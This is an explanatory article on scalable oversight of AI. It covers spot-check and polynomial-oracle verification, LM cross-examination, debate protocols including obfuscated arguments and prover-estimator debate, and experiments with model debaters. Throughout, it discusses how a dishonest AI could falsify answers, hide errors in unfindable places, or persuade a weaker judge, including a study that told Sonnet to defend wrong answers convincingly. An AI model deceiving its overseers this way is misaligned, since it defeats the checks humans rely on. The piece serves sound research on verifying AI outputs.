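Imagine that an AI goes through 10,000 customer complaints, predicts whether a person would say that each is about delivery, and reports that more than half are. Suppose the true share is 40%. A dishonest AI then has to falsify just over 1,000 answers, or 10% of them. In a simplified form, the version of the protocol that uses cryptography works like this:

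1. The AI works out all 10,000 answers and sends the judge a digital fingerprint of the list. Changing any answer would change the fingerprint.
2. The AI proves that the answers on its list lead to its conclusion. Since the answers are already filled in, this calculation doesn't consult anyone, and the classical methods work again.
3. The judge picks 2/ε answers at random. The AI reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the judge puts the same questions to people.

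With ε = 0.1, the judge needs 20 human answers, and the false report goes undetected with a probability of about 0.12, or about 0.002 with 60 answers. These numbers would be the same for a million complaints. The fingerprint has to come first, because an AI that knew which answers the judge would check could get those right and falsify the others. The method assumes that the AI can't break the cryptography behind the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues have another version without that assumption, but it needs more human answers when later questions depend on earlier ones.

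If the true share of delivery complaints were 49.9%, the AI would need to falsify only about 0.1% of the answers, and 60 checks would probably miss them all. Spot checks can therefore support a conclusion only when it holds by a wide margin.

Chen and colleagues use the contract as their opening example, but it is not robust either, because one bad passage changes the verdict. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would not help with the contract. If 100 people judge each passage, the AI can hide the bad one by falsifying about 50 of the 100,000 answers, or 0.05%. The judge would then need 2/0.0005 = 4,000 human answers, while asking one person about every passage would take only 1,000.

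### Oracles that are polynomials

In the other setting, the procedure doesn't need to be robust, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial, meaning the powers in its formula stay small. The judge can then ask for the polynomial's value at points that don't correspond to real questions, as it did with 5 and 7.

The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions to the oracle and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, asks the AI for the value of each polynomial there, and consults the oracle once to check whether the second value is the correct answer to the first. If even one answer is false, the AI's answer polynomial differs from the true one, and the two agree at very few points. In a calculation of a million steps with an oracle of degree 1,000, they could agree at no more than a billion points, while the judge would choose from at least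 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Databases are the most natural use, since anyone can convert a database into a polynomial of this kind. For example, an AI could search an archived copy of the web and report that no page mentions a certain side effect of a drug. The judge could check the report with a single lookup in the converted archive, and would catch the AI even if it had hidden only one page. But the lookup returns the polynomial's value at a random point, which generally depends on every entry in the archive, so someone the judge trusts would have to convert the whole archive and answer the lookup.

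No one has such a polynomial for human judgement. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

Both methods also require the judge to have a description of the procedure the AI should follow. The judge can use them to confirm, for example, that an AI followed a plan for reviewing research on caffeine, but not that the plan was good. Chen and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 leaves open how to check tasks that people don't know how to do, and they have not yet tried the protocols on real tasks.

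### Judges who make mistakes

Chen and colleagues take human answers as the definition of what is correct. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the person as a judge who may misread a record or slip in a calculation. They allow for this with a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, where

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly done check, and *c* is the lowest chance that the judge does the check properly. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the judge accepts when the score reaches 20. In the graph game, *q* is 1/2. If the judge makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the score, so five passes are enough.

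A conference schedule with 100 requirements is much harder to check this way, because a random check can miss a clash 99% of the time. If the organiser does only 90% of checks properly, *q̄* is 0.991 and the schedule has to pass 332 checks. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker, since it takes 200 checks. If the organiser's mistakes are independent, a clash would escape both times with probability 0.01.

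Longer reviews also make it more likely that a true claim is rejected, because each check is another chance for the AI to cite the wrong record or for a tired person to make a mistake. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, each check has an 80% chance of exposing a false claim if done properly. The person does the first check properly 98.5% of the time and becomes slightly less reliable with each one after that. The review then needs at least 2 checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 10%, and no more than 11 to keep the risk of rejecting a true one below 20%.

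Several short checks can still be better than one long one. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices). A person could redo the multiplication, or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check, which multiplies the tables by a random column of 0s and 1s and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. At the human error rates Zhang and colleagues assume, a person redoing the full multiplication could miss a wrong product 6.2% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% for five short checks. They chose the assumed rates for illustration and have not tested the method with people.

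### Consistent answers and true answers

In most conversations with a language model, no one knows how likely a question is to expose a false claim. The questioner can still look for contradictions, as Socrates did. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another to find them. In one example, a model generated the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. When questioned, it answered that emperors didn't commonly wear beards and that no known record shows Augustus with one, so the examiner rejected the claim.

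The examiner saw the claim, asked questions and follow-ups, and then gave a verdict. It asked about seven questions on average. Cohen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. When ChatGPT examined its own claims, it caught 71% to 77% of the false ones, and about 75% to 85% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking "Are you sure?" caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims.

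They then read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those in which the examiner had accepted a false claim, the model being examined had also given a false answer to at least one question. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked how many it has, the model answered eight, "each of which is the point where three edges meet". That describes a cube, whereas an octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each.

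More questions might not have exposed this mistake. Eight corners with three edges each make 12 edges, which is the right number for both an octahedron and a cube. The examiner could then ask how many faces an octahedron has. If the model correctly answered eight, its answers would contradict each other, because by Euler's formula corners minus edges plus faces must equal 2, and 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. If it answered six, as for a cube, its answers would be consistent, and only an examiner who knew something about octahedrons would object. When a model examines itself, the examiner has the same false beliefs.

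A model's answers may agree with each other only because it makes related mistakes. In an interactive proof, by contrast, the judge ends with something it can check itself, such as its own coin flip or a calculation.

### Accepting only some answers

A judge that can't verify every answer might still be able to identify the answers more likely to be right. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests this with pairs of language models. One model, the defender, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five specific claims. The other, the questioner, is usually smaller and can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim. The exchange lasts up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable only if the questioner accepts it and the defender never changes it.

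They used 198 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

| Defender and questioner | Test | Accepted unchanged | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
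| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The GPT-5.4 pair's results show that a weaker model can be a useful questioner. The Gemini pair's accepted answers were almost as accurate as the GPT-5.4 pair's, but so were the answers it didn't accept, so the questioning did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The figures for a pair can also vary. Zhang and colleagues report 93.5% accuracy for the two Claude models on GPQA, with only 55% of the answers accepted.

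On HLE, the answers that Haiku accepted were less accurate than the rest, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. If so, a questioner that raises no objection may know nothing about the subject.

These defenders were giving what they took to be the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question, and Haiku accepted 6.1% of them. When they also told Sonnet that the questioner was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%. In an ordinary run, Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, or 14.9%. Sonnet made its honest mistakes mostly on hard questions but had to lie about easy ones too, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that honest mistakes are harder to catch than lies.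 Sonnet also hadn't been trained to deceive Haiku.

A simpler way to choose answers is to ask the model the same question eight times and accept the answer only if it is the same every time. For Sonnet on GPQA, this accepted 72% of the answers, and 91.5% of those were right. Questioning by Haiku did worse, even when Haiku had to raise at least one challenge before accepting. It accepted 65% of the answers, and 89.9% of those were right, though it used about six model calls per question instead of eight.

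Checking whether Sonnet repeats its answer and having Haiku question it work better together, because the two methods make different mistakes. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions, and Haiku's questioning rejected 8 of those answers. It also rejected 27 of the 130 correct answers that Sonnet gave all eight times. The answers that passed both tests were correct 96.3% of the time and covered 54% of the questions.

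### When to withhold an answer

Whether a judge should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. If the harm is *k* times the good, an answer is worth giving only if its probability of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 9, the threshold is 90%.

At that threshold, the GPT-5.4 pair should give only the answers its questioner accepted. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, its 83 right and 2 wrong accepted answers score 65, while answering all 198 questions would score −242. The Claude pair's accuracy in the table is 84.2%, so it should give no answers unless it also requires eight identical answers.

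Abstaining also has a drawback, since the GPT-5.4 pair would withhold 71 right answers along with 42 wrong ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest passing withheld questions to a stronger model or a person, but did not test this. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a judge who runs out of time before the score reaches the threshold also rejects the claim. Such a rejection means only that the evidence was insufficient, and an interface could tell the user so.

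To decide when to abstain, a developer needs to know how accurate the accepted answers are. Sedoc and colleagues could see the reversed result on HLE only because they knew which answers were right. They say the reversal warns of an incompetent questioner without the need for an answer key, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison requires knowing the right answers. Results on one set of questions also may not carry over to another. Haiku's results on GPQA, for example, would have been a poor guide to its results on HLE.

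## Errors that a challenger cannot locate

If a defender writes out every step of its argument, an honest challenger can check them all and name a false one. When the argument is too long for that, the two sides can break the claim into parts and debate only one of them. But the challenger then has to know which part to dispute, and it may be certain that the claim is false without knowing where the argument goes wrong.

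### Obfuscated arguments

In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI, people who knew physics argued in front of judges who knew little. Whenever a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the team changed the rules to stop it. For instance, a dishonest debater could force a draw by repeatedly moving the debate to a pointless question, so the team began deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing what to discuss next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can keep accepting deductions until the debate gets there, then win and recover the points. A dishonest debater who looks for a mistake in a correct argument loses points without finding one.

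In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", which defeat this rule because the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. To build one, the defender picks a statement related to its answer that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the statement is true and that the answer follows from it, then supports each of these claims in the same way, and so on.

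A version in pure logic shows how well this can hide an error. To defend a statement S, the defender picks a statement B that neither side can settle, then claims both "B implies S" and "if B implies S, then S". In logic, "B implies S" is false only when B is true and S is false. If S is true, both claims are true. If S is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. The defender can split each claim again with a new B. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and if the original answer was wrong, exactly one of them is false. A challenger who can't settle any of the Bs can only say that each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

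Barnes and Christiano thought that, for every physics puzzle they had studied, they could build an obfuscated argument from ordinary-sounding claims instead of such odd ones, which a judge might well distrust. They saw no way to find the flaw except to look at every claim. Their evidence was informal. In 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, and had not firmly established the problem by experiment.

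### A factor that neither side can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Finding the factors can be much harder. No known algorithm recovers two large random primes from their product in polynomial time, and RSA encryption relies on this.

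Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Suppose a defender claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the defender divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false. The challenger knows this from running the Miller–Rabin test, but it has to choose a range to dispute without knowing which one contains the factor. If it picks the wrong one, the rest of the debate is about a true claim and the defender wins.

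In the debate about primes up to 16, the challenger could count the primes in each half itself. In this debate, a challenger that always knew which half to dispute could find the factor in about a thousand choices and so break the encryption. The defender doesn't know where the factor is either, but it doesn't need to, and it has done almost no work.

For arguments like this, the chance *d* that the challenger faults a false claim is close to zero, so by the survival formula the judge learns almost nothing when a claim survives.

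### Why the judge can't reject every such argument

The judge could rule against the defender whenever the challenger says that the argument contains an error it can't find. This rule would stop the false claim about RSA-2048, but it would also let a dishonest challenger defeat true claims. Suppose an honest defender says that RSA-2048 is not prime because the test classifies it as composite. The defender supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never classifies a prime as composite. The challenger replies that one of the steps must be wrong, though it doesn't know which.

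In both disputes the judge sees a complicated argument, a defender who says errors are unlikely, and a challenger who says there is one somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. If one of 1,024 claims is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 90% chance of missing it. The protocol therefore loses completeness if its rule favours the challenger and soundness if it favours the defender.

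Barnes and Christiano don't think the example about primes would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest side could explain that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of an enormous number, so failure to find an error is stronger evidence than failure to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and depended on many claims being right. They began writing out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims before it was half done. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims.

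The judge also couldn't insist that debaters give the reasons that convinced them. A physicist may know from experience which approach to a problem will work, but an honest debater has to replace that intuition with steps a layperson can follow. The resulting argument may be so long that even the physicist couldn't find an error in it. In a later discussion, Barnes gave translation as another example. A model that has learned a language only by reading it may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to give a short argument that the translation is right.

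These results lowered Barnes and Christiano's expectations of debate. They had hoped that debaters could show that an exponentially long argument was true by exploring a small part of it. The proofs behind that hope assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to questions in MA, so in practice the defender must be able to write down the whole argument. MA is like NP, except that the judge may use random checks and accept a small chance of error.

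Doubly-efficient debate accepts this limit, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why doing so may take too much computation. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each using a shortcut it learned in training, and justifying each shortcut to a person takes another 1,000 steps. The full argument then has a million steps. If the challenger could name one doubtful shortcut and have the defender justify only that one, the defender would write out 2,000 steps. But the challenger may not know which shortcut gave a wrong result.

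As a remedy, the same post suggests letting the challenger test whether the defender can answer questions of the disputed kind. In the example about primes, the challenger would multiply two secret primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the defender whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy wrongly says no, the challenger shows the judge the factor. This works because it is easy to make up a factoring problem together with its answer. For other problems, such as the proof-of-work puzzles used to mine cryptocurrency, making up a puzzle with a known answer can be as hard as solving one. A reader also pointed out that the copy could reply that it doesn't know. The judge would then need reason to think the made-up problem was no harder than the original, and no one had worked out how to state that condition precisely.

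### Asking the challenger for probabilities

In June 2025, a new protocol relieved the challenger of having to find the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the defender the prover and the challenger the estimator, because its only job is to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, the debate goes as follows:

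1. The defender states its answer, and the challenger gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The defender says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. It also divides the claim into a few sub-claims that would together settle it.
3. The challenger gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true and false answers, and works out what those answers would imply about the claim. This tests whether the challenger's new probabilities agree with its earlier one.
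5. The defender picks a sub-claim, and the two sides repeat the process on it.
6. When they reach a sub-claim simple enough for a person, the judge decides whether it is true.

If the challenger's probability for a claim was *p*, the defender's reward for that round is proportional to

*a*(*v* − *p*)

where *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, and *a* is +1 if the defender said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". Whatever the defender gains, the challenger loses. The defender also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more probable the challenger considers its answer.

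Suppose a dishonest defender divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The challenger gives each sub-claim a 0.9 probability of being true. If the defender picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Saying that 0.9 is too high also gains nothing on average. In ordinary recursive debate, the defender won because the challenger couldn't find the error. To win here, the defender has to know more about where the error is than the challenger's probabilities express, and it doesn't, because it hid the error from itself too.

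Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for dishonest arguments in general. Whatever strategy the defender uses, some challenger can give probabilities that the defender can't distinguish, on average, from the true answers. The proof starts with a challenger that considers all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever the defender could gain by detecting a difference between the challenger's probabilities and the true answers, the probabilities are adjusted to remove it, until no difference large enough to matter remains. The number of adjustments is limited, so the final challenger needs only moderately more computation than the defender.

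No one could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough challenger exists, but training still has to find one. The bound on the challenger's size also grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round. Ten sub-claims alone contribute a factor of about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only when the defender divides each claim into very few sub-claims.

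### Stability

The protocol also has to protect an honest defender from a challenger who gives probabilities that are too low. Suppose a claim is true and depends on 100 steps that all have to be right, but the challenger gives it a probability of only 0.2. The challenger can say that there is an 80% chance that exactly one step is wrong, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step then has a probability of 0.992, which is consistent with 0.2 for the whole claim. The defender gains only 0.008 when the judge finds a step correct, whichever step it picks.

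The challenger can't hide its lie this way if the claim follows from any two of three sound pieces of evidence. To keep the claim at 0.2, it has to give an 80% chance that at least two pieces are wrong. The average probability it gives the three pieces is then at most 0.47, so the defender can pick a piece rated at or below that and gain at least 0.53.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the difference as a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the examples, ρ is 100 for the chain of steps and 1.5 for the three pieces of evidence. Under the protocol, each round's reward is ρ times the previous round's. An honest defender may lose early rounds, but a lying challenger must eventually contradict itself or the judge, and the defender then gains more than it has lost.

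If the argument is stable and all the sub-claims are answered correctly, the defender's average reward is therefore at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds. If the defender lies, the challenger can bring that reward close to zero. The protocol gives up some completeness to keep its soundness, since an honest defender may lose when the argument is unstable, but a dishonest one still gains nothing by lying.

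In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. Barnes pointed out that a judge could always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was how to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, and Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved it for the original examples.

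Another reader asked what would happen if the defender knew where the flaw was and the challenger didn't. Irving replied that the protocol is for two copies of one model, or two very similar models, so that the challenger knows what the defender knows. A stronger defender could make arguments that the challenger can't counter.

The 2025 proof also contained an error. The main theorem did not hold under the paper's definition of stability, which limited the errors in each sub-claim's probability given the answers to earlier sub-claims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and joined the paper as authors. Their correction limits the errors in each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

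### A trial with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with this protocol from start to finish. The training used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The defender and the challenger both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

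Guan and Hou trained the challenger by comparing its probabilities with the larger models' verdicts on the sub-claims. These verdicts give the challenger more help than the protocol does, because the protocol's judge rules only on the last sub-claim. They trained the defender with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding sub-claims on which the challenger was wrong and for reaching correct answers.

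Neither model learned its role. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its errors fluctuated without a clear trend. The defender's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model hardly changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows some of what went wrong. The defender's first sub-claim did not capture the original claim, and its second had little to do with the first. The challenger gave probabilities close to 0.5 throughout, even though it had access to the passage. A verdict on the last sub-claim reveals little about the original answer when the sub-claims don't bear on the claims they are supposed to support, so the rewards based on these verdicts were mostly noise.

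Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not teach it in practice, and they regard this as a structural problem rather than a result of the models' size. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right. They list small models and limited computing power among its limitations, and the defender had little training. It was updated once every five rounds, so in the main run of at most 100 rounds it had no more than 20 updates. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original work were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments at all. Guan and Hou's experiment doesn't fill that gap, because it didn't test obfuscation. Its debates were short, and no one planted hidden errors in them.

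### Challenging an argument for being fragile

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which the challenger gives no probabilities. As before, the defender divides its claim into sub-claims, but it also states an answer to each one. If the challenger shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual answers, the defender loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, according to weights described below, and the process repeats with that sub-claim. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim picked, and the defender wins if its answer was right.

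In their main example, an AI agent has done a piece of social science and wants to show that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The defender says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the defender has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. The challenger picks one of the papers that the defender counts as support, and its chance of picking a false one is at least

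(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

The challenger doesn't need to know which papers are wrongly listed. For example, if the defender lists 66 of 99 papers as support but at most 49 of the 99 are supportive, then at least 17 of the 66 are listed wrongly.

Now suppose the defender says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If the defender is wrong about even one of them, the majority is reversed. To be sure of finding that error, the challenger would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the challenger object to such an argument without checking anything.

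Li and colleagues extend the same idea to rules other than majority vote using fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. A set of sub-claims is decisive if reversing the defender's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. The challenger gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every decisive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

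Every decisive set contains at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. When only 50 papers support the claim, any one of them is decisive alone, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

The challenger picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the defender's conclusion is false, its false answers form a decisive set, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the challenger picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. That answer becomes the new claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After *d* levels, the chance of reaching a false answer that the judge can see is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

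Suppose the defender divides every claim into 99 sub-claims and there are three levels. The complete argument then ends in 99³ = 970,299 small questions. The table gives the chance of catching a false claim, in the worst case:

| What the conclusion requires | ρ | Chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, when two thirds of the answers support it | 4 | 1 in 64 | About 190 |
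| A majority, when 50 of 99 answers support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

Each run that reaches the bottom requires one human judgement. In the first case, 190 judgements replace nearly a million. In the last case, having people answer all 970,299 questions once would be quicker.

If the judge never makes a mistake, one loss in any run is enough to reject the claim, because an honest defender with a suitable argument never loses. But if people gave the wrong answer 1% of the time, an honest defender would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs. Asking three people each time and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 6%, as long as their mistakes were independent.

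Li and colleagues' protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways, one of which is that its guarantee applies to each question separately. The earlier guarantee concerns the defender's average reward over many questions, so a defender trained to equilibrium may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Even one dishonest answer could do serious harm if it concerns the safety of a bridge or a drug.

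The players' best strategies are also simpler. In prover-estimator debate, the challenger's winning strategy depends on what the defender does, so the theory treats the defender as moving first and the challenger as adapting. In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, the best choice whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they have not trained any models with the protocol.

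### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgements can't be much smaller. Suppose a judge wants to be right with a probability of at least 1 − *e*, whether the claim is true or false. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, the judge needs at least

(1 − 2*e*)ρ*ᵈ*

human judgements. With ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 58, compared with about 190 runs of their protocol.

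The proof uses the fact that any method of checking covers some answers less often than others. If a judge asks *m* questions, there is always a decisive set of small questions from which the judge has at most an *m*/ρ*ᵈ* chance of asking any. A dishonest defender could give wrong answers to exactly those questions. Unless the judge asks one of them, the judge sees the same thing as if the claim were true.

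This holds even if an honest challenger helps the judge and both can see the entire argument and question the defender as much as they like. The proof assumes, as does all earlier theoretical work on debate, that the only way to get people's answers is to ask them. It would not apply to a protocol that could use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, although Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could write those judgements out as code. A protocol might also succeed by exploiting the limits on the defender's computing power.

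### True arguments that the rule excludes

A long proof is the clearest case of an argument that is true but fragile. Every step has to be right, so ρ equals the number of steps, and the challenger wins by pointing this out. The challenger wins the same way against a claim that every passage of a contract is sound or every line of a program works.

Li and colleagues consider the rule reasonable for arguments that rest on human judgement. If each step is somewhat uncertain, people should distrust a conclusion that an error in any one step could overturn. This reasoning is less convincing for contracts, where a single comma can matter. If the models can write out all 970,299 answers, doubly-efficient debate can still settle such a claim with one human judgement, because the challenger checks everything itself. The rule excludes fragile arguments that are too long to write out in full.

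Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring the defender to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and to debate only the claims that depend on human judgement. People would still have to check the wording of each theorem, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that this often takes an expert. For example, if the theorem treated Java ints as ordinary whole numbers, Lean would accept a proof of Bentley's program despite the bug.

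A defender can sometimes replace a fragile argument with a more stable one. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on separate lines of evidence. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. Ten papers that all use the same faulty data set could make a claim look much more stable than it is.

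Barnes would prefer a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is wrong, so their failure to find a flaw in a long proof is some evidence that the proof is correct, even though it is fragile. Debaters cannot tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048, so their failure to find one is little evidence that the number is prime. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept the proof and reject the claim that the number is prime, whereas a limit on ρ does not distinguish between them.

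## Tests of whether criticism helps a judge

The proofs about debate assume a challenger who can find the fault in a false claim and a judge who can check it. Researchers test how well real models and people do these jobs by running debates on questions with known answers and counting the judge's mistakes. The debaters are usually language models with no training in debate.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

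The earliest tests used criticism without a debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that criticism written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for AI-written code in 2024. The models sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

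Early debates mostly used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. Michael and colleagues then hid the passage from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, and debate did better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with AI debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate still did better than consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably do better than the judge answering alone.

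### A challenger that is free to agree

The closest test of one-sided challenge is the proposer-critic experiment that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026. The defender writes a solution, the challenger agrees or disagrees with it, and each side makes two more speeches. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is right. This judge sees the task and the solution throughout, so the challenger has no hidden evidence to reveal.

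The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a pattern and fill in a grid. In June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems, many at olympiad level. It compared debate with showing the judge only the solution, and with open consultancy, in which the defender explains its own solution without an opponent.

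The judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and another for wrong answers. The F1 for right answers combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way from the answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be correct 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378, because it would never reject a wrong answer.

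| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
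| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The May paper covers the five pairings on logic and code. Debate scored about 0.14 to 0.16 higher than consultancy for the two logic pairings and the larger Qwen pairing, and made no clear difference for the other two. The Qwen result depended partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, consultancy's score rose and debate's advantage fell to 0.073.

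Debate helped mostly by making the judge endorse fewer wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, the rate of such endorsements fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which the judge rejected correct solutions hardly changed. A defender explaining its own work tends to make the judge agree whether or not the work is correct. The challenger gave the judge something specific to examine, such as an input on which the program fails. In training, endorsing a wrong answer is the worse mistake because it rewards the model for flawed work.

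The later speeches added no measurable benefit in those three pairings. A judge given only the solution and the challenger's opening statement reached the same verdict as one given the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On code, debate still outperformed consultancy when a second consultant was added, so its advantage there did not come simply from using more computation.

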